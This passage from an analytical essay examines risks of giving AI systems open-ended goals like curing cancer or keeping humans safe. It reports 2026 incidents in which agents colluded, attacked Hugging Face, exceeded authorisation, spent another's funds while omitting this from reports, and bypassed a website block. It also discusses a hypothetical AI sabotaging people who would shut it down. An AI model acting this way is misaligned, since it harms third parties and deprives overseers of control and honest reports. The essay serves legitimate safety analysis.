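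These objections are convincing against the theorem as a forecast. However, the argument about curing cancer does not depend on counting random goals. The hospital would deliberately choose a reward that put testing drugs first, and in both of the orders that do so, staying on is best. The theorem's weakness therefore does little to weaken the basic argument for instrumental goals. The important question is whether the system also has scruples, and how strong they are.

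### Knowing and caring

Defenders of the classic case have long replied that an AI can understand what people mean without caring about it. Carlsmith quotes the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care", and Bostrom made the same point about the AI that produces smiles. Understanding people could make such an AI more dangerous, as it does a con artist.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the answer to modern training. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and trainers mostly don't know why a system acts as it does. One model might refuse the tumour plan because it cares about patients, and another because similar refusals were rewarded in training. Their answers to Thorstad would look the same. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced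 systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand helpfulness or honesty without being motivated by either, but he thinks that understanding makes the motive more likely. Developers first train a language model on human writing, so it has concepts such as "honesty" and "harmlessness" before they start to shape its conduct, and its motives can form around those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until quite recently. This weakens Soares's comparison with contraceptives, since the people who use them are ignoring a goal that natural selection could not have given them.

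Carlsmith also cites as evidence that researchers who look inside AI models often find patterns that match recognisable human ideas, although he warns that these are the patterns researchers are likely to find. Fairly basic training has also produced decent behaviour that carries over reasonably well to somewhat different situations. He complains, fairly, that people who worry about alignment often count each bad incident as evidence that the problem is hard but don't count the many uneventful cases as evidence that it is easier. He wrote the essay shortly before he was due to start a job at Anthropic, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

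Carlsmith accepts that a system that pursued even slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough would create a world with almost nothing in it that people value, and he does not conclude that a superintelligence would be safe with an open-ended goal. He places his hope in motives about conduct, such as an aversion to deceiving people or resisting shutdown, which he thinks can work even if they are somewhat strange. Image-recognition programs, for instance, make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. A system with such motives and some long-term goal might still look for the nearest strategy that the motives don't rule out. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and says it is extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power.

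### What agents did in 2026

Events in 2026 were harder tests than the one GPT-4o answered. The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

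OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone and attack a practice target through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets could not be beaten that way. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most seem to have hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work. They wrongly believed that OpenAI was using an automated scorer that would read the record of what they had done and reject answers obtained by the wrong method.

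The agents appear to have understood their instructions well enough. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended, and no case in which an agent decided the attack was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice target. Another accepted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One refused to take part, and another kept its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

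The figure of 700 in 1,200 does not mean that most of OpenAI's agents would join an attack, because nearly all of the tens of thousands never used the message board, and those that found it were often already looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they say it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

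Smaller cases also show that a model can recognise a limit without respecting it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a model that needed test currency to finish a job. It found some in a stranger's account, considered whether using it was ethical, decided that the money was worthless and effectively abandoned, and spent it. The currency did have no monetary value, but the model left its source out of the final report, and OpenAI took three months to discover the incident. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the account holder's permission with "its own judgment about likely harm". A superintelligence that did this while trying to cure cancer might decide that it did not need patients' consent.

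Another OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Its notes included doubts about the ethics of this at several stages, but it carried on. A second AI model graded the work and did not consistently flag the breach. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has suggested that something similar could explain the Hugging Face attack. If a grader misses cheating and rewards it, training makes cheating more likely. That would explain how a system could know the rules and still have learned to break them. This remains a hypothesis, because Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

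Some cases did not involve a knowing breach. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that Anthropic asked an unreleased model to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice version was unavailable, the model submitted the real form on the actual website. In July another Anthropic model, told to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. This looks more like the carelessness that vague instructions tend to produce. Mint also describes a more encouraging case: a model abandoned an attack once it recognised that its target was a real organisation and not a simulation. Anthropic called this a positive sign but said it needed to do more testing.

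Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a newer case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was an unintended effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

### How often agents overstep

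Companies and journalists report the alarming cases, so a list of incidents can't show how common they are, but planned tests give a better idea. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents' unauthorised actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 92% of the runs had none.

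Rates are higher in some tests that measure smaller breaches. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its assigned folder and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing the job. Giving the agents more reasoning effort made no significant difference to how often they overstepped, which suggests that they weren't simply failing to think the instruction through. They also overstepped about as often when doing so could directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it could not. If moral understanding was guiding the agents, they should have been more careful in the harmful cases.

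In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), agents sometimes took more access than the user had allowed, or went beyond what the user had asked for, even though no attacker urged them to break the rules. The tasks did not force them to either cheat or fail, because the agents had a permitted route to the goal as well as a forbidden one that looked useful.

The wording of the request also matters. *OverAct* (2026) tested seven models from four families in areas where privacy matters. The models often looked up more information than a request strictly needed, and they did this much more as requests became less specific. The test used a strict standard, so some of the extra information may have been harmless or even helpful. But a superintelligence that behaved the same way might treat a very vague request, such as "reduce crime", as permission to look at almost anything.

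Overstepping also affects how people measure and release new systems. METR found in June that its estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depends on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

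### From breaking rules to seizing power

Together, these results weaken one part of Thorstad's case. He treated GPT-4o's moral reasons as a sign that a language model would not pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the consequences. In 2026, agents more capable than GPT-4o sometimes gave the right moral reasons against an action and took it anyway. The ability to explain instructions is therefore not enough to keep a system within them.

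His distinction between degrees of power-seeking holds up much better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some support for Goal Pursuit, because they sought access and credentials they had no right to. Wijk and colleagues used AI to help analyze 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, but did not check these classifications carefully. Still, many agents took the access in the hope that it would prove useful, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict.

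The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted control over humanity. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found no link between the company's computers and its own task. Agents often tried to get past automated security checks but rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people. All this fits Carlsmith's observation that when present systems misbehave, they are mostly pursuing aims that people can recognise, such as finishing the job. But it doesn't show how far the agents would have gone, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

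People who accept these facts still disagree about how alarming they are. Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. According to Hindustan Times, he said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and warned that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. A sceptic can answer that lesser misconduct doesn't imply a plan to seize power, since employees cheat on their expenses every day without plotting to overthrow the government.

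But "cure cancer" is a dangerous instruction for any system that treats a rule as less important than the result and is capable enough that nobody can stop it in time, even if it doesn't want power over humanity. In July, most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and the company locked out the rest the next day. A superintelligence with the same attitude to rules might be much harder to stop.

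## "Keep humans safe": when protection becomes control

The job of keeping humans safe never ends, and people want many things besides safety. Even if designers allowed for both facts, people might gradually stop governing themselves. "Keep humans safe" still sounds the least dangerous of the four goals, because most of the frightening plans in the classic case involve hurting somebody, and this goal seems to forbid them. For example, a system that gave the whole population tumours to speed up its drug trials would obviously be failing to keep people safe.

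### A job that never finishes

Bostrom uses the term infrastructure profusion for a failure in which a system turns most of the resources it can reach into equipment for pursuing its goal, at people's expense. In one of his examples, a system asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computers. *Superintelligence 12* explains that a modest goal can lead to the same result, because an agent asked to make ten paperclips can always use better scales and more cameras to check its count.

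The goal "keep humans safe" never looks finished, because someone is always at risk of an accident. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million. Suppose a system starts from that toll with a road-safety budget of $1 billion a year, and each doubling of the budget halves the deaths. After ten doublings, it spends about $1 trillion a year and about 1,100 people die. After 17, it spends $131 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, and nine people still die. A system that cared only about safety would move money from roads to heart disease once that saved more lives, but it would have no reason to leave any for things that don't make people safer, such as concerts.

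Surveillance works much the same way. Many old people fall in bathrooms, so a camera in every bathroom would probably save some of them. Most people would still refuse the camera, but their embarrassment doesn't count as a danger under the goal "keep humans safe."

One participant in the reading guide's discussion recalls the economist Herbert Simon's point that people rarely look for the best possible answer and instead pick one that is good enough. Another participant suggests letting the paperclip agent stop when it is, for example, 89% to 95% certain that it has met its goal. This is a sensible way to limit a paperclip order, since being one paperclip short does little harm. To limit "keep humans safe" in the same way, someone would have to decide how many deaths a year are acceptable, which would be politically difficult.

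A system with the goal of curing cancer would see people who want to switch it off as an obstacle, but one with the goal of keeping humans safe could also see them as a threat to the people it protects. Suppose it prevents a million deaths a year, and a party that promises to switch it off has a 10% chance of winning the next election. The system would calculate that the party puts an expected 100,000 lives a year at risk. Because the party's members are humans too, the system has a reason not to hurt them, but it could still sabotage their campaign by losing their leaflets or offering their best candidate a job abroad. It might believe it was protecting them from their own bad judgment.

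The system might be right that more people would die if it were switched off. Designers could try to make it accept shutdown anyway, but they would have to add that requirement to the goal.

### What people trade safety for

People accept some danger to see their parents, get to work or enjoy riding a motorcycle. A rough calculation about roads shows how much depends on the value they place on these activities.

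We can compare three road policies for the whole world. The first keeps the current rules. The second imposes strict speed limits that reduce average speeds by 10%. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) says that each 1% rise in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%, so if this also works in reverse, the limits would prevent about a third of road deaths. The third bans driving except for ambulances and essential deliveries. For this example, we can assume that 100,000 people a year would still die under the ban, and that people would rate their loss of freedom, compared with today, at 10 points out of 100 under the strict limits and 80 under the ban.

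To compare the policies, we need to know how many deaths people would accept to avoid losing one point of freedom. The last three columns add the cost of lost freedom to the deaths, at three different exchange rates, so the lowest number in each column is the best:

| Policy | Deaths a year | Freedom lost | Total cost at 5,000 deaths a point | Total cost at 20,000 deaths a point | Total cost at 50,000 deaths a point |
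|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 1.16 million | 0 | 1.16 million | 1.16 million | **1.16 million** |
| Strict speed limits | 0.77 million | 10 | 0.82 million | **0.97 million** | 1.27 million |
| Ban on driving | **0.10 million** | 80 | **0.50 million** | 1.70 million | 4.10 million |

If only deaths count, the ban is clearly the best policy. If freedom also counts, the ban is best when a point of freedom is worth fewer than about 9,600 deaths, strict limits are best between that and 39,000, and the current rules are best above 39,000. The system cannot work out how many deaths a point of freedom is worth from better forecasts of road deaths or from the instruction "keep humans safe".

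The system could try to work out the rate from what people do now. They put up with 1.16 million deaths a year, so perhaps they value a point of freedom at more than 39,000 lives. But the person who enjoys the speed is often not the one who dies. According to WHO, more than half of the people killed on the roads are outside a car, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists. And 92% of deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, some of which might have chosen safer roads if they could have afforded them. Existing traffic laws therefore don't show what the people at risk would accept. A single rate for everyone would also be crude, because a ban that hardly bothers someone in central Paris could make a nurse in a remote village lose her job.

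### Early warnings in fiction

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots adopt something like the driving ban and then apply the same reasoning to everything else. The robots, called humanoids, exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over the driving, keep kitchen knives away from people and build houses with doors that only humanoids can open. Their inventor, Sledge, made them to protect people from themselves after his earlier discoveries had led to a terrible war. When he tries to destroy the humanoids, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up believing that they are wonderful. The main character, Underhill, sees this and hastily assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, though he has nothing left to do but sit with his hands folded.

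The humanoids follow the "guard" part of their instruction far better than the "obey" part. Sledge meant them to protect people, and they do, so this is hard to call perverse instantiation. But he did not say what people should remain free to do.

Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a similar rule. They may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists have to work briefly near radiation that is safe in small doses, but their robots keep rushing in to drag them out. The company solves the problem by making some robots whose rule only forbids injuring people. One of the company's experts points out that such a robot could drop a weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

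Asimov later applied the rule to humanity as a whole. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers manage the world's economy, and a few businesses run into small, unexplained problems. The people who lose their positions belong to a society that opposes the computers. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the computers arranged this, because humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. The politician she is talking to is horrified, but she is pleased because wars and famines have ended. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot lets the Earth slowly become radioactive because he thinks humanity will do better if it has to settle other planets.

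Novelists decide what their robots do, so these stories are not evidence of how real systems would behave. But Asimov's computers reason about their opponents much as a system that counted only lives might reason about the party that wants to switch it off. They act on this reasoning without violence, and most people in the story never notice.

### Life in a moral zoo

Suppose designers solve these problems and build a system that knows how much people value freedom, accepts correction and does only what they would want. Price and Vold think a serious worry would remain, which they call the "destination problem". People who rely on machines as moral guides and gatekeepers may give up their autonomy, an important part of being human. The machines might restrict people so skilfully that nobody notices, and Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

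They concede that losing a freedom can be progress, as when people lost the freedom to keep slaves, send children to work in factories or smoke in restaurants. In their less dramatic example, an AI system that allocated a health service's resources could be fairer and more efficient than the present arrangements, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Many patients would accept that. Because some choices are worth losing, the objection has more force when applied to the power to decide which choices people should lose. People argued about child labour for decades before they banned it, and they could have changed the law back if the ban had gone badly.

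The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. People might be unfree in the same way under a superintelligence that let them do nearly everything they wanted. However, citizens already live under governments that could crush any one of them, and many still count themselves free. They can vote, and their governments also need them to work, pay taxes and fight.

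Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that advanced AI could end the dependence of economies and governments on people without any system seizing power. They think these institutions serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and because they can't function without human work. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

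This could happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to those that don't. People also have less reason to spend years training for work they expect a machine to do, so fewer will be able to take over the work again. A hospital might hand its rotas to an AI one year, its budget the next and its choice of treatments the year after, with better results each time. After 20 years, the board could still have the legal right to overrule the AI but have no members who know how to run a hospital.

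Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could disempower people. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks rich. In "relative disempowerment", people may live well but have less and less influence over what the economy is for. A system that kept humans safe would prevent the first, but it could oversee the second without failing at its task, because nobody would be in danger. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough.

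Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios show a society heading towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He objects that they include feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it, although people have often fought over new technology and changed its course. Events in 2026 give his view some support. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and that protesters held a "March Against AI Extinction" in London in November.

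Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they point out that unions lose leverage when employers can replace workers with AI. If so, the resistance Jedlička expects would have to come early, while a strike can still stop something that matters. He may be right that people will resist, but they may not do it in time.

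### Warnings from inside the industry

According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fears that "we intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to far more capable AI systems and can't recover it. He also fears that one person, company or country will become much too powerful. An AI system that always obeys its owner protects against the first danger but makes the second worse if the owner is a tyrant.

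Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further on 22 November 2026, writing: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, although nobody had yet verified the proof. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He wants technology that gives everyone more power over their own life. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* adds that he criticised the industry for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only how to build it safely remains to be worked out.

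Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point but complained that Wang offered no alternative and did not say that Meta would slow down or stop. In a separate post, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of making AI improve itself. That might slow the arrival of superintelligence, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because many customers want AI so that they can stop making certain decisions themselves.

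### Seat belts, vaccines and the cost of refusing

People who find talk of a moral zoo exaggerated can point out that most of us already accept a lot of protection. Many countries require drivers to wear seat belts and children to be vaccinated before they start school. WHO says that a seat belt can halve a car occupant's risk of death, and few people feel diminished by wearing one.

Seat-belt laws are a good answer to anyone who objects to every restriction, but people can repeal them. Michigan required all motorcyclists to wear helmets for more than 40 years, then in 2012 allowed many adults to ride without them. According to the WHO, wearing a helmet correctly can reduce the risk of death in a crash more than sixfold, so the change probably led to more deaths. Someone can think the decision was stupid and still want Michigan to be able to make it, but an AI system that counted only deaths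 would have tried to prevent it.

Designers could instead make autonomy part of the goal. A system that gave it enough weight would let people make many of their own decisions, including bad ones, which would be a great improvement on the humanoids. But choosing what the system should measure is hard. If it counts choices, it could give people many products to choose from but no say over the law. If it asks people whether they feel free, it might get the answer that Underhill gave. It would do better to track whether people can still overrule it, and whether they sometimes do. Even that could mislead, because people should rarely need to overrule a system that is usually right, but they would also rarely overrule it if they had forgotten how to object.

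Refusing help also does harm. More than 3,000 people die on the roads every day. If the strict speed limits in the table would prevent 390,000 deaths a year, then a country that debates them for five years will lose people it could have saved. Road injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, so many of those who die are too young to have ever voted, which makes it harder to defend the delay as self-government.

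But governments could prevent some of those road deaths without handing control to an AI. WHO reports that ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021, without a superintelligence. They invested in safer roads, and other countries could do the same or ask an AI system which measures would save the most lives in each town. Many governments would ignore the advice, as some have ignored similar advice for decades, and deaths rose by 17% in WHO's African region while they fell by 36% in its European one. The deaths that result from ignoring such advice are a real harm of letting people decide. How much weight to give them depends partly on whether people could take back control from a system once they had allowed it to overrule them.

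### Hinton's artificial mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people should stop expecting to remain in charge. He expects clever AI agents to pursue survival and control as instrumental goals, and he thinks attempts to keep them submissive will fail. Instead, he wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. According to Harrison Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Hinton said in August 2025 that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

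He also has an answer to the worry that a superintelligence would rewrite itself. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told a festival in Tenerife in October that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to remove the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer. A system that already cared about people would have the same reason to protect its good values as Soares's system had to protect its bad ones from correction. But the argument only works if developers get the values right first, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that nobody has a reliable way to do that.

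Harrison Dupré doubts that maternal instinct in humans is as dependable as Hinton supposes. Many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately, and research suggests that they often learn to over time. This is a fair criticism of the word "instinct", but Hinton could drop the word and still hope that AI systems will come to care about people.

A bigger problem for anyone who values autonomy is that Hinton's proposal treats adults as children. A baby can make its mother come by crying, but it can't decide what she does next. A toddler who screams at a car seat gets strapped in anyway. That is right for a toddler, since WHO says child restraints can cut infant deaths in crashes by 71%, but we don't usually treat adults this way.

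Hinton could reply that good mothers let their children take risks and want them to become independent. That would make the comparison much more attractive, but children become independent because they grow up to be as capable as their parents, and people would not catch up with a superintelligence. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our* mother, one of his slides described such an AI as wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and he described the maternal proposal as the best he could do so far. He is trying to prevent extinction, and someone who thinks extinction is the likely alternative may be willing to accept a maternal AI.

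## Delegating within limits

People can get a lot of help from an AI system without putting it in charge. They already hand decisions to others whose aims differ from their own. Investors use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. This makes sense because the adviser and the doctor know much more than the people they serve. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* when the same reasoning justifies relying on an AI system whose values are only partly right.

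### When imperfect alignment is good enough

Herrmann and colleagues weigh a system's accuracy, value alignment and reach. Accuracy is how well its beliefs fit the facts, and value alignment is how closely its objectives match those of the person who delegates to it. Reach is the range of options and problems open to it. For example, a system that can run a thousand laboratories has more reach than a chemist with one.

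Their simplest example can be put in medical terms. A tumour is either type A or type B, and the hospital thinks the two are equally likely. One drug is worth 1 point against type A and −1 against type B, and a second drug has the opposite values. If the hospital chooses for itself, either drug is worth 0 on average.

An AI system has better information. When the tumour is type A, it gives type A a probability of 80%, so it expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points from the first drug and −0.6 from the second. When the tumour is type B, it gives type B a probability of 90%, so it expects −0.8 points from the first drug and 0.8 from the second. The system is never certain, but it always picks the right drug, so delegating the choice is worth 1 point.

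This assumes that the system's goals match the hospital's exactly. Suppose instead that the system favours the first drug, valuing it one point more than the hospital does. For a type B tumour, it values the first drug at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, so it still chooses correctly and the hospital loses nothing. If it valued the first drug 2 points more, it would prescribe that drug every time, and the hospital would do no better than if it had chosen the drug itself.

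Handing over every decision takes far more trust. If the person and the system share the same values, the person must have what philosophers call "total trust". This means that whenever she learns that the system expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that amount too:

E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every amount *t*

Here E_π is the person's expectation and E is the system's. If she learns that the system expects a drug to save at least 10,000 lives, she must then expect at least 10,000 too. The same must hold for harvests, burglaries and anything else that could affect a decision. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a person will prefer the system's choice or be indifferent in every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the system.

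Herrmann and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a system whose values may differ from the person's. For any two actions, if she would prefer one after learning everything the system believes and wants, the system must prefer it too. She may disagree with the system at first, since she may learn from it, but she has to end up agreeing almost completely.

The proof shows why even a small disagreement can cause trouble. If the person and the system would still disagree about one pair of actions, she could face a choice between only those two, and she would then do better to choose for herself. The system with a mild preference for the first drug was harmless when the wrong drug did a lot of damage, but it would choose badly if the other drug were better by only half a point.

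Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires much less agreement. In another of the paper's examples, a person will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%, but she knows he is much too cautious. It is certain to rain if he says 60% and certain to stay dry if he says 40%. She should let him decide, whatever the price. At a price of 0.5, he buys only when it will rain. At very high or very low prices, he does what she would have done without him. She would still disagree with some of his choices, because at a price of 0.9 he turns down the ticket even when it is certain to make money.

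Reach can also justify delegation. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, which pay 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and she leaves the last one shut. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also open two more boxes, which pay 2.5 and 5. If each of them is equally likely to face any of their own boxes, Alice makes 0.67 on average and Bob makes 1.9. She would gain from letting him act for her even if he kept a fee of 1. But if Bob's extra boxes had contained something terrible, his reach would be a reason not to delegate.

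### Ranking compounds and reducing crime

The request "rank these 500 compounds by expected toxicity" does well on all three measures. The chemist can check the system's accuracy by including some compounds whose toxicity she already knows. A slight misalignment, such as a preference for unusual molecules, would probably waste a few laboratory tests. The system's reach is limited to producing a list, which she can discard.

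"Reduce crime" is a poor goal to delegate. The system's accuracy is hard to check, since recorded crime can fall while the number of offences stays the same. People disagree about what should count as success, so it isn't clear whose values the system would have to match. The system might be able to read everybody's messages or make a million victims less likely to call the police, which no police chief could do alone. The goal also covers so many kinds of decision that giving it to a system comes close to delegating everything.

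The theorem shows that an imperfectly aligned system will do worse than the person in some possible decision, but delegating such a goal can still be rational if the system does better on average. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about crime and does one point better than the police chief in all but one of them. The city still comes out well ahead if the system does 5,000 points worse in the remaining decision, but far behind if it does 20,000 points worse. Whether to delegate therefore depends on how bad the worst decision could be, which is what people are least able to estimate for a superintelligence.

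For small, repeated decisions, people can learn whether to delegate by trying it. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chose whether to delegate and saw the results. The simulated person usually settled on the right policy, but the researchers warn that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

Their framework also assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and always choose whatever they expect to be best, which real AI systems often don't do. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if delegating everything is risky even with such orderly systems, it must be riskier with disorderly ones. That is a fair defence of their warning, but it doesn't support their more hopeful result, since a chemist who trusts a system with rankings because it has ranked well before is relying on it to behave consistently.

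### Systems that only answer questions

One way to limit delegation is to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, though Yudkowsky objected that finding good answers already takes goal-directed work. Yoshua Bengio thinks developers can avoid this problem by changing how they train the system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a design called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

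According to the designers of Scientist AI, how much of an agent a system is depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and what actions it can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, can be very intelligent and still have hardly any way to act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent without having goals. Its designers expect it to help people choose which experiments to run by predicting how each might turn out.

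However, AI systems may develop goals in training that nobody intended. Language models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the writing they imitate, and rewards for answers that people like can teach them to influence people. Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, complains in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that most AI learns "to imitate, to please".

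Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose two changes. The first is to separate claims from facts before training starts. If the training data included a company's press release saying that its new cancer drug is safe, the system would learn that the company said so on a certain date, not that the drug is safe. It would then have to explain why the company said so. Perhaps the drug is safe, or perhaps the company wants to sell it.

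The second change is "consequence invariance", which means that the effects of the system's answers cannot influence its training. For example, a predictor trained only on how well it explains a fixed set of data has no incentive to flatter users, unlike a chatbot that is rewarded whenever a user is pleased.

Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the sort of disaster they describe, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster requires 50 wrong answers, and the predictor has a 10% chance of giving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 50 is one in 10⁵⁰. However, a single flaw could produce all 50 mistakes at once, so the argument depends heavily on training not encouraging such a flaw. They argue that consequence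 invariance removes the most obvious pressure towards one.

The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also judges the predictor against the best estimate that the data allow, so a predictor could match that estimate and still miss a danger that could not be inferred from the data. The whole design depends on separating claims from facts, and nobody has yet supplied a complete method for doing that.

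### How answers become actions

A system with no goals can still change the world through its answers. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose may lead her supporters to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. A second copy could check whether publishing an answer would do harm.

This is a reasonable solution for election forecasts, but it is less useful in medicine, where people ask questions to act on the answers. If every cancer laboratory asks the same predictor which drug target looks best, its answers will in practice determine what the field studies. An unintentional error could mislead them all for years, whereas laboratories today make different mistakes.

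Users can also give goals to a system designed to have none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, then telling it what happened after each step. A hospital might ask every morning, "What should we do next to cure cancer?" and do whatever the system suggested. The hospital would then be using an oracle as a sovereign, with its staff carrying out the system's decisions.

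Many customers will want an agent from the start because it does the work as well as describing it. Bengio proposes having the predictor check the agent's actions before the agent takes them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates what might go wrong. If the risk is too high, a guardrail blocks the action. *AI Safety* recommends adding independent checks and other controls so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

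Guardrails have trouble with small risks that add up. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each just under the limit. The chance of at least one serious harm within a year is about 97%. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to assess the plan as a whole, which is harder than assessing a single action.

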